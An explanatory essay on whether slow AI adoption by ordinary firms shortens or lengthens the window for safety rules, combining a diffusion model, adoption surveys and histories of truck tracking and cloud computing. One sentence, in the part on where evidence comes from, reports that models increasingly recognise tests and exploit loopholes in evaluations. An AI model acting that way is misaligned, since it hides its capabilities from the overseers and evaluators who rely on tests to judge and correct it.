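# Whether slow adoption of AI by ordinary firms widens or narrows the window for safety rules

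## What is the window for AI safety rules, and how can the pace of adoption move it?

AI safety rules are the laws, standards and enforcement practices that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some bind frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others bind deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, such as hospitals, banks, law firms and factories. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, while most ordinary firms adopt a new technology years after its first users, and many then use it only a little.

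People in policy debates draw opposite conclusions from the slow adoption of AI. *Labour in the AI Era*, a chapter of the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2024–25, says that unreliable systems and missing infrastructure were holding back large-scale use, and that such barriers "create a window for policymakers". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes a similar view. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and argue that because harm occurs when people deploy AI, there is less reason to "fret" about how fast capabilities improve.

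Others see slow adoption as a reason to hurry. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which AI progresses quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them. They report that some experts find this combination particularly worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until developers decided to deploy it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave the question open, noting that experts disagree about how long deployment will lag. Policies built for rapid deployment may therefore come too early, they write, while policies that assume slow adoption may prove too weak.

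People who are calm about the window for AI safety rules and people who are worried about it can both be right if they have different harms in mind. Showing this requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### From invention to ordinary use

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor split technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products people can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use to more people and firms. A reviewer of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research: a developer builds a new language model (invention), someone turns it into a better research tool (innovation), and law firms take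 it up in large numbers (diffusion).

The last step, adoption, can take a long time even when the product is free and available to anyone online. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption means use, which requires people to change their habits and firms to change their procedures.

Sarma and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction. They separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it reaches widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, because they are forecasting different events. This distinction is more relevant to safety because a dangerous capability can matter from the day it exists.

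Other companies usually operate between the developer and the final user. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats application deployers, enabling platforms and end users as separate stages of the supply chain. A rule can therefore apply to the company that trained a model or to the clinic that uses a scheduling tool built on it, and the clinic may start using AI many years later.

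Firms like that clinic are the late adopters, also known as the long tail. Many are small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models AI adoption as an investment decision under uncertainty, offers a reason for their lateness other than ignorance or inertia. Waiting is rational for a firm when committing now would mean losing a valuable option and a trial would teach it little that carries over to the next generation of models. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make today's hard-to-reverse system worth buying. If the model is right, rapid progress could itself keep some firms waiting, and there would be no reason to expect the gap to close just because the models get better.

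### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to set rules for a new technology is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

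*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that control gets harder because the people and institutions around a technology adjust their behaviour to it, and because groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

Knowledge about AI also often comes only from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone had already noticed the problem. Forecasting is not a very good substitute for actual use. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, published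 predictions in 2021 that turned out remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society.

So in Collingridge's dilemma, widespread use lets regulators see the harm but also makes it difficult to undo. Slow adoption should delay both effects. Whether regulators gain or lose depends on which effect is delayed longer, and the dilemma as Collingridge stated it does not settle that.

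Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Putting dates on the dilemma

Three quantities turn this into something one can calculate. The evidence date is the date by which regulators know enough about a harm to write a fitting rule. The lock-in date is the date after which a rule comes too late, because the harm has happened or the practice has become too entrenched to change. The window runs from the evidence date to the lock-in date. Regulators cannot use all of it, however, because they also need rule-making time: the time from the decision to act until a rule is in force and officials are enforcing it. What they have left is

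**usable time = lock-in date − evidence date − rule-making time**

If the answer is positive, an informed rule takes effect that many years before lock-in. If it is negative, the rule takes effect after the damage is done, and governments have to either act on thin evidence before the evidence date or deal with the consequences afterwards.

Collingridge proposed ways out of his dilemma, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. Several of them change a term in this formula. Keeping alternative technologies available and managing entrenchment both delay lock-in. Making a technology more tolerant of error reduces the damage while regulators are still learning.

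The pace of adoption enters through the dates. A standard way to describe how a technology spreads is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of firms using the technology in year t, m is the year in which half of them use it, and b sets the pace. The curve is nearly flat at first, steepens up to the midpoint, then levels off as the last firms join. Rearranging it gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = b(t − m), so the odds that a given firm is a user grow at the constant rate b. To find how long adoption takes to get from a share p to a larger share q, write this equation for each share and subtract. The midpoint m drops out, which leaves

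time from p to q = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / b

The time adoption takes to rise from one level to another is therefore proportional to 1/b. Going from 10% of firms to 90% takes about 9 years at b = 0.5 and 22 years at b = 0.2.

### An illustration with two harms

The numbers that follow are an illustration. They do not describe any actual use of AI.

Suppose 2% of firms use AI in some risky way. Regulators will understand the risk once 10% of firms do, and they will then need five years to get a rule into force.

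An *adoption harm* becomes permanent once enough firms have adopted AI. For example, firms might hand a certain kind of decision to AI, dismiss the people who used to make it and let the old procedures lapse. Here the harm locks in at 50% adoption, when going back is no longer realistic.

A *frontier harm* comes from the most capable models, regardless of what ordinary firms do. For example, a model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. In the illustration, the harm arrives ten years from the start, and late adopters cannot change that date.

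| | Fast adoption (b = 0.5) | Slow adoption (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence date (10% of firms) | year 3.4 | year 8.5 |
| Rule in force, five years later | year 8.4 | year 13.5 |
| Half of firms have adopted | year 7.8 | year 19.5 |
| Usable time, adoption harm | −0.6 years | +6.0 years |
| Usable time, frontier harm in year 10 | +1.6 years | −3.5 years |
| Usable time, frontier harm in year 5 | −3.4 years | −8.5 years |

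The rule against the adoption harm arrives about seven months too late if adoption is fast, and six years early if it is slow. Slow adoption has the opposite effect on the rule against the frontier harm, which arrives three and a half years late instead of a year and a half early, because regulators wait longer for a tenth of firms to show them the problem.

The chosen numbers determine whether usable time is above or below zero, but not whether slower adoption lengthens or shortens it. For an adoption harm, slower adoption delays both the evidence date and the lock-in date, but it delays lock-in more because 50% comes later on the curve than 10%. For a frontier harm, it delays only the evidence date, which leaves less time for a rule. With these numbers, the rule against the adoption harm is in time when b is below about 0.44, and the rule against the year-10 frontier harm is in time when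 b is above about 0.34, so both succeed only in the narrow band between those values. At b = 0.4, regulators have roughly six months to spare on the adoption harm and nine on the frontier harm.

If the frontier harm is only five years away, no pace of adoption leaves time to wait for evidence, because rule-making alone takes all five years. The only remedies are then to start before the evidence is in or to make rules faster.

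### Where the evidence comes from

The illustration assumes, questionably, that regulators learn about the frontier harm by watching ordinary firms, even though those firms have nothing to do with that harm. This is sometimes true, since officials and legislators often act after visible trouble, but they could also learn from tests on the models themselves. If testing yielded adequate evidence in year 2 regardless of the pace of adoption, the usable time for the year-10 frontier harm would be three years under both fast and slow adoption, and slow adoption would no longer be a disadvantage. If tests could reveal the adoption harm as early, regulators would have 0.8 usable years with fast adoption and 12.5 with slow.

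Sarma and colleagues give similar advice. They argue that security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, which requires evaluators to have access to frontier systems before deployment, while labour policy can respond to job losses and wage changes as they appear. They add that responses such as retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments need to start on them beforehand. In terms of the formula, governments do part of the rule-making before the evidence date. If they leave all of it until afterwards, the rules can still come too late for an adoption harm.

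Evidence from the frontier does not depend on adoption, but it is hard to get and can still come late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before deployment. Reports of incidents at developers could supplement evaluations, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) finds significant limits in the European Union's duty to file them. As examples of what underreporting could hide, it cites an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month.

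Treating the pace b as constant is also a simplification. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI systems will help with their own deployment, in which case a slow start would be a poor guide to the later years. Governments can also influence the pace. India's Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* (2026) presents it as a policy choice, on the grounds that uncontrolled deployment could displace workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. The frontier date may also depend more on adoption than the illustration assumes. If slow adoption reduced sales and left less money for training new models, the frontier harm would come later too.

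For an adoption harm, the share s should probably measure depth, meaning how much of firms' work depends on AI, rather than breadth, the share of firms that use it at all, because a firm that has merely tried a tool can drop it. Breadth can run far ahead of depth. In a McKinsey survey cited by India's Economic Survey, 88% of organisations used AI somewhere in 2025, but only 7% of those users had fully integrated it. By breadth, adoption is well past the illustration's lock-in point, but by depth it is short of the evidence point. A firm's own deployment record can also mislead. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* shows that a company with many disconnected pilots may be failing to commit or may be building skills it will use later.

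The effect of slow adoption therefore depends on whether a particular harm becomes hard to reverse as ordinary firms come to depend on AI, or can arrive from the frontier before most of them adopt it. For a frontier harm, the effect also depends on where the evidence comes from. Slow adoption leaves regulators less time to act if they can learn about the harm only from widespread use, but not necessarily if they can learn about it from the developers' own models.

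## How far has AI spread among ordinary firms?

About a quarter of American firms with employees were using AI in the autumn of 2026. The estimate comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share rose from 17.3% in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the health-care consultancy Kent Applied republishes the survey results.

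The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses into six panels and surveys each panel once every 12 weeks. Most firms do not reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10% from November 2025 to February 2026, when the Bureau added a longer set of questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses still responded, so random error in the national figure is small. But the figure could be biased if firms that ignore the survey use AI more or less than firms that answer it, and a larger sample would not fix that.

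AI use generally rises with firm size, but the smallest firms use it slightly more than those with 5–19 employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October by firm size. The share using AI was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100–249 and 27.9% among those with 50–99. Among smaller firms the share varied little: 23.8% for those with 20–49 employees, 22.1% for 10–19, 21.1% for 5–9 and 23.3% for one to four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, offers a partial explanation: young firms, which tend to be small, are active users.

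AI use among American firms varies more sharply by industry. At the end of 2025, according to Allen, about 33% of firms in professional services and 30% in finance used AI, and the figures in the note imply only about 12% in manufacturing. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists farming, transport and construction among the industries that lag nationally. So late adopters in the United States are often firms that do physical work, whatever their size.

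In Europe, AI use seems to depend more on firm size. In Britain in June 2026, 49% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. The gap is wider in Latvia. Its statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, reported in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) that 62.9% of large firms used AI, compared with 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 15.3% of small ones.

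### Two changes of question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could fairly answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the share of businesses answering yes to the old question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The new wording immediately raised the share to 17 or 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in the question, so joining the two series would overstate how fast adoption grew.

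Allen calculates that the rewording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Manufacturers had been using AI in the office, and the old question missed much of that use. Bonney and colleagues found that adopters use AI most in sales and marketing (52% of them), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least in production, distribution and sourcing.

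The second change was to the wording of the question. In September 2026 an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" for official purposes, and from 19 October the Bureau began asking whether firms used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced the question's examples, dropping machine learning and voice recognition and adding others such as "SI-powered data analysis". Willison, writing just before the first results came out, wondered whether the new language would confuse respondents. It does not seem to have confused many. Kent Applied puts use at 24.2% for the fortnight ending 18 October and 25.0% for the one ending 1 November. Had the summer's growth continued, the second figure would have been nearer 26%, so the new wording may have lowered it by about a point, but two surveys are too few to tell.

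Short-term changes in this survey have misled people before. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data in which adoption among large companies appeared to fall from around 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, adoption in the same size group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

### Why the estimates differ so much

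Other sources put adoption far higher. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. On that measure, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports an adoption rate of 55.9% for September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries conducted with central banks, found that 69% of the firms used AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found 35% among firms with ten or more staff.

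| Source | Who was counted | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms with employees | Fortnight to 1 November 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same population, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 32% |
| Benaich, from Ramp data | US businesses in Ramp's payments data | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
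| Allen, from an Atlanta Fed survey | US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 78% |
| Allen, from a household survey | US workers | November 2025 | The worker uses generative AI for work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 69% |
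| ONS | UK firms with 10 or more staff | June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Centrālā statistikas pārvalde | Latvian firms | 2026 | At least one AI tool | 18.5% |
| Benaich, from a McKinsey survey | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Estimates of AI adoption vary partly because some count firms and others count workers. Allen notes that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Big firms adopt AI more, so weighting firms by employment raises the average adoption rate.

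Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting alone seems to explain less than a quarter of the gap between the Census Bureau's unweighted figure of 18% and the 78% from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, since it raises the Bureau's figure only to 32%. The rest must come from other differences, such as which firms take part, who answers for them and how they interpret the question.

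Allen suggests that respondents to the Census survey may still think it asks about substantial use, because the Bureau originally worded it to screen out trivial use. About one in ten did not know whether their firm used AI. Senior executives probably know more, but Allen adds that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Some staff also use AI without any decision by the firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 23% of firms have workers who use AI in their tasks, more than the 18% that use it in a business function.

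The Ramp index understates AI adoption in some ways and overstates it in others. It misses free tools and AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes. But businesses that manage their spending through Ramp are unlikely to be typical, and the index counts a business as an adopter after a single small payment. The index offers little support for the claim in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". The technology news site TechInformed reported 56% for July 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* described a slowdown in August, and the September figure was 55.9%.

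The Census count is the most relevant figure for a rule that every deployer must follow, because it shows how many separate firms the rule would reach. Employment-weighted figures are better for judging how many people work in places that use AI. The McKinsey figure is not much use for either purpose, because over a third of the survey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

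### Many users, little dependence

Most adopters seem to use AI in ways they could easily drop, not to run a core process. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of adopting firms use AI in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to assist with tasks that people still do. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number.

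In June 2026 the ONS began asking firms how extensively they use AI. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more staff reported extensive use, or about 3.5% of all firms of that size. Among adopters with fewer than ten staff, 17% reported extensive use, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. But large firms are more likely to use AI at all, so the share of all firms using it extensively is nearly the same in both groups, at 4.8% of the smallest firms and 4.4% of the largest. These are first results, though, and large firms were much more likely to be unsure how much AI they used.

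Spending is even more uneven. TechInformed reports that the median adopter in Ramp's data spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% spent $7,401. Twelve dollars would not buy each employee an ordinary chatbot subscription. Spending is not surging either. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, a pace that would compound to about 22% a year.

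Ramp's data also provide decent evidence that people start most of the work businesses do with AI. If AI agents were working around the clock, businesses' use of AI should not fall at weekends, but Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that it follows the same weekly pattern as ordinary company spending. This does not rule out autonomous systems altogether, because an agent that handles invoices or customer complaints would also be busiest when other businesses are open.

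Use is also light. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

Unsurprisingly, few firms notice an effect from AI, given how little they use it. More than 90% of the executives saw no effect from AI on employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89% saw none on sales per employee. In the Census Bureau's supplement of late 2025 and early 2026, Tabarrok notes, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3% said it had increased and 2.0% said it had decreased because of AI. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

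Executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7% on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that the few job cuts so far are more common among firms that use AI in more functions and have invested in changing their operations. Once those factors are taken into account, workers' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant link to cuts. This is a correlation, but it suggests that regulators who want early evidence about jobs should look at the small group of firms that use AI deeply, because an average over all adopters would mostly reflect firms where little has changed.

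### How fast is adoption growing?

The logistic formula turns any two of these shares into a rate. The odds that an American firm used AI were 0.173/0.827 = 0.209 in mid-November 2025 and 0.246/0.754 = 0.326 in early October 2026. The two surveys are 46 weeks apart, or 0.88 years, so

b = (ln 0.326 − ln 0.209) / 0.88 ≈ 0.50 a year

This is the rate of the fast-adoption case in the earlier illustration. The same calculation works for the other series that have a start and an end.

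| Series | Start | End | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, any business function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.50 |
| US firms, old Census question | 5.7%, September 2024 | 9.6%, September 2025 | 0.56 |
| UK firms with 10 or more staff | 12%, September 2023 | 35%, June 2026 | 0.50 |
| Latvian firms | 12.2%, 2025 | 18.5%, 2026 | 0.49 |
| US workers, any use of generative AI for work | 31.0%, November 2024 | 40.7%, November 2025 | 0.42 |
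| US workers, daily use | 9.1%, November 2024 | 12.0%, November 2025 | 0.31 |

The four series on firms use different questions and start from different levels, yet all imply a rate of about 0.5 a year. The definition of use therefore affects the level much more than the pace. The Census Bureau's rewording in November 2025 raised measured use from 10% to 17.3%, an increase that would take about 15 months at that rate.

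Daily use by workers, the closest measure here of depth over time, grew more slowly. At a growth rate of 0.31 a year, half of American workers would use generative AI every day in about 2032. At 0.5 a year, half of firms would use AI in some way by around the end of 2028. Breadth is therefore following the fast case in the earlier illustration, while depth lies between the fast and slow cases. The finding on depth is tentative because it rests on only one year of data on daily use.

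The pace has not been steady either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that use hovered between 17% and 20% from December to early May. Calculated separately, the growth rate was about 0.4 up to mid-April and about 0.6 from then until October. Firms did not foresee the faster growth. Bonney and colleagues reported in the spring that about 22% expected to be using AI by the autumn, and the actual share was two points higher. Firms have also overestimated growth. TechInformed, summarising a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in late 2023 firms expected the share of users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

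The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, but some may never have a use for it. If the ceiling were 60% of firms, the same two Census figures would imply a faster rate, about 0.6, because adoption would already be closer to its midpoint. But growth would level off sooner, and half of all firms would be using AI at the end of 2029, about a year later than if every firm eventually adopted. These curves are nearly identical in their early stages, so the data so far fit them about equally well.

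### Why firms wait

Earlier ONS research found that British firms most often cite difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise as barriers to adoption. These barriers should shrink as AI gets cheaper and easier to use. But *Pilot Early, Commit Late* uses real options theory to model the value of keeping one's options open, which can grow as the technology improves.

The model has two dates. At the first, AI has capability m, and a firm with skill k can earn k × m from using it after paying a one-off cost I. At the second date, AI will have a higher capability M, which nobody knows in advance but which has an expected value of μ. The firm can deploy now, wait, or run a pilot that costs p and raises its skill by ℓ. With δ as the discount on future earnings, the three choices are worth

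deploy = km − I + δ(k + d)[m + ρ(μ − m)]

wait = δ × E[max(kM − I, 0)]

pilot = −p + δ × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

Here E is the expected value, d is the skill a firm gains by deploying, and ρ is the fraction of future improvement that a system installed today can absorb without further spending. When ρ is low, an early adopter is stuck with an ageing system. The "max" terms mean that firms that waited or ran a pilot can see the new technology before deciding whether to buy it, so they keep the upside of progress and avoid the downside.

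A numerical example in the paper shows how faster progress can delay deployment. Suppose ρ is 0.2, and expected capability at the second date rises from 1.8 to 2.4 times today's level. Deploying now becomes slightly profitable, as its value rises from −0.098 to 0.016. But it falls further behind both alternatives, because the value of waiting rises from 0.014 to 0.160 and that of a pilot from 0.117 to 0.726.

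This is because a firm benefits from extra progress in proportion to how much it can use. A firm that has already deployed can use only a fraction ρ of that progress, while a firm that waits can use all of it if it eventually deploys. With the example's other values, extra progress favours waiting over deploying now whenever the chance of deploying later is above 25%. If ρ were 0.8 instead, extra progress could never favour waiting, and with expected capability at 1.8, deploying now would be best.

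These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the model on data from real firms. It also leaves out competition, so it ignores the customers a firm could lose to rivals using AI while it waits. Its author works for an investment firm that focuses on AI and business software. More fundamentally, the argument applies only to spending a firm cannot get back. A company can cancel a chatbot subscription at the end of the month, so the model cannot explain why three quarters of American firms do not use AI at all. For many of them, the barriers in the ONS research seem a more likely explanation.

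The model more plausibly explains why firms that adopt AI make only limited use of it. A firm that pilots an AI tool counts as a user in the Census survey, but it may have good reason to delay rebuilding its operations around a tool that could be outdated in a year. The share of firms using AI would then grow quickly while their use of it deepened slowly, which is the pattern in the data.

If this is right, the depth of firms' AI use may not keep growing at its present pace. Firms holding back for the same reason could all start using AI more deeply at about the same time, for instance if progress slowed or new systems became easy to upgrade. Lock-in would then come sooner than regulators would predict from the shallow use of 2026.

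## How long did telematics, cloud computing and electricity take to reach ordinary firms?

Figures on firms' use of AI go back only a few years, too short a time to show how long shallow use lasts or what ends it. Older technologies have longer records. Truck tracking, cloud computing and electric motors all spread more slowly than AI is spreading now, although the difference is smaller in how deeply firms use the technology than in how many use it. In trucking and factories, the main gains came years after firms installed the equipment, once they had learned to organise their work around it.

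### Tracking computers in trucks

Telematics is the use of on-board computers to monitor vehicles. Two kinds of device began to spread among American trucks in the late 1980s. Trip recorders logged a truck's speed, hard braking and engine faults for managers to read once the truck was back at base. Tracking systems did all this and also reported the truck's location, often by satellite, while it was on the road. They let the dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads, exchange messages with the driver.

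Knowing a truck's location is valuable because the truck earns money only when it is carrying something. A good dispatcher finds each truck a new load close to where it drops the last one. Before tracking and mobile phones, drivers more than about 25 miles away were out of radio range and stopped every three or four hours to phone in, so dispatchers often did not know which trucks would soon be available.

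The economist Thomas Hubbard, in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003), studied the spread of both devices using US Census Bureau surveys of truck owners. His data cover about 36,000 truck-tractors (the front halves of tractor-trailers) in 1992 and 23,000 in 1997. The share with tracking systems rose from 11.1% to 24.9%, while the share with trip recorders barely moved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. For tracking, the logistic formula gives

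b = [ln(0.249/0.751) − ln(0.111/0.889)] / 5 ≈ 0.20 a year

At that pace, half of truck-tractors would have had tracking by about 2003 and 90% by about 2014. The rate for trip recorders was under 0.02, so they had almost stopped spreading. Two decades later, a federal rule required most long-haul drivers to log their driving hours electronically.

The two devices spread at such different speeds probably because only one of them did much for dispatching. This is harder to establish than it sounds. Trucks with tracking covered many more loaded miles than trucks without it, but owners may simply have fitted it to their busiest trucks. Hubbard therefore split each truck's work into two parts:

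loaded miles in a year = loaded miles per shift × number of shifts

Better dispatching should raise the miles per shift, while the number of shifts mostly reflects demand for the truck. The Census Bureau asked owners how many weeks a truck was in use, not how many shifts it worked, and a truck can work one shift in a week or many. Hubbard used the age of trucks to convert weeks into shifts, assuming that old trucks go out less often than new ones but can do as much per shift.

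He gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose new trucks are in use for 10% more weeks than old ones and cover 20% more loaded miles. He assumes the extra miles all come from extra shifts, so 10% more weeks must mean 20% more shifts. Now suppose trucks with on-board computers are also in use for 10% more weeks but cover 25% more loaded miles. Extra shifts account for 20 points of that, and the other five come from using each shift better.

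Using 1997 data, Hubbard estimated that trucks with tracking covered about 13% more loaded miles per shift than trucks with neither tracking nor trip recorders, or roughly one more medium-distance haul a week. Trucks with only trip recorders covered an estimated 2% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since about a quarter of trucks had tracking, he estimated the industry-wide gain at 3.3%, worth some $16 billion a year.

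In 1992, trucks with tracking showed no measurable gain. This supports Hubbard's argument that tracking caused the later improvement, because if the early adopters had simply been better-run firms, their trucks should have performed better in 1992 too. He could not rule out that the firms that adopted between 1992 and 1997 were unusually good. But he also suggested that the gain was delayed because software only later began to show trucks on a map instead of listing their positions as text, and because dispatchers needed time to learn how to use the information. The trade press of the time reported that firms had first treated the systems as a substitute for the telephone.

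This matters for the evidence date, which the earlier illustration put at 10% adoption. Tracking had reached 11% of truck-tractors in 1992, four or five years after it came on the market, and a careful study at that point would have found that it made no difference to how well firms used their trucks. Regulators who rely on evidence from early adopters may miss the effects that appear once people learn to use a technology.

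The trucks that got tracking last were mostly those with the least use for it. A firm that moves gravel from a quarry to nearby building sites, for example, already knows where its trucks are and which way they will travel empty. Adoption in 1997 ranged from 44% of trucks pulling vans (plain enclosed trailers) on long contract hauls to 7% of companies' own trucks pulling specialised trailers within 50 miles of base. Long-haul trucks with vans accounted for about three quarters of the total gain, while the short-haul specialised trucks accounted for less than 1%, although they made up 12% of the fleet.

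The most popular tracking system leased for $100 a month, under 1% of the cost of running a truck, so cost was not much of an obstacle. Hubbard concluded that the gain for the average truck in 1997 was probably close to zero, which makes late adoption look rational. But among companies' own vans on short hauls, he estimated that adopters gained about 40%, though only 15% of those trucks had tracking. The adopters may have been the few firms with a lot to gain, or many of the others may have been missing out. The surveys do not identify the trucks' owners, so they cannot show whether small firms adopted last.

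### Cloud computing

Cloud computing lets firms rent storage, software and processing power over the internet instead of buying their own. Small firms are often late to adopt a technology because they cannot spread its upfront cost over many sales, and renting removes most of that cost. If that cost were the main obstacle, small firms should have adopted cloud computing about as fast as large ones.

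Cloud use rose from 0.3% of US firms in 2010 to 7% in 2016, according to *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research summary of work by the economists Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri on more than a million firms. It was highest among firms with fewer than 25 employees, at 10 to 15%, and lowest among those with about 100. Firms with 500 or more were in between, at 5 to 10%. Young firms also adopted it faster than old ones. Personal computers and e-commerce, by contrast, spread first among large, old firms.

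The summary describes adoption as more than doubling every year, but going from 0.3% to 7% in six years takes growth of only about 69% a year. The 7% average is also odd, because adoption was 10% or more among the smallest firms, and most American firms are that small. The sample may have contained too many larger firms.

An official survey found less of an advantage for small firms. Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, analysed the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which went to about 850,000 firms and asked about 2017. Among firms with any IT needs, 78% bought at least one cloud service. That figure includes estimated answers for firms that skipped the question or did not know; without them it was 54%. Cloud use cannot have jumped from 7% to over 50% in a year, so the two studies must have measured different things. Use generally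 rose with firm size, but among firms with fewer than ten employees, 74% of the youngest used the cloud, compared with 58% of the oldest, the lowest share of any group. The cloud seems to have suited new small firms, which had no existing systems to replace, more than small firms in general.

In Europe, large firms led in cloud computing from the start, and their lead grew. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) covers firms with at least ten staff. From 2014 to 2018, use rose from 35% to 56% of large firms, but only from 17% to 23% of firms with 10 to 49 staff. By 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 85% of large firms and 52% of small and medium-sized ones bought cloud services. If use among large firms grew steadily, it passed 52% in about 2017, so the smaller firms were about eight years behind. This estimate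 is rough because the older figures include Britain.

Eurostat's figures leave out firms with fewer than ten staff, which may partly explain why they differ so much from Bloom and Pierri's. EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* reports that the share of EU firms using paid cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025. That implies a logistic rate of 0.15 a year, slower than truck tracking. The rate was the same over the last two years of the period, so there is no sign that cloud adoption sped up as the services matured.

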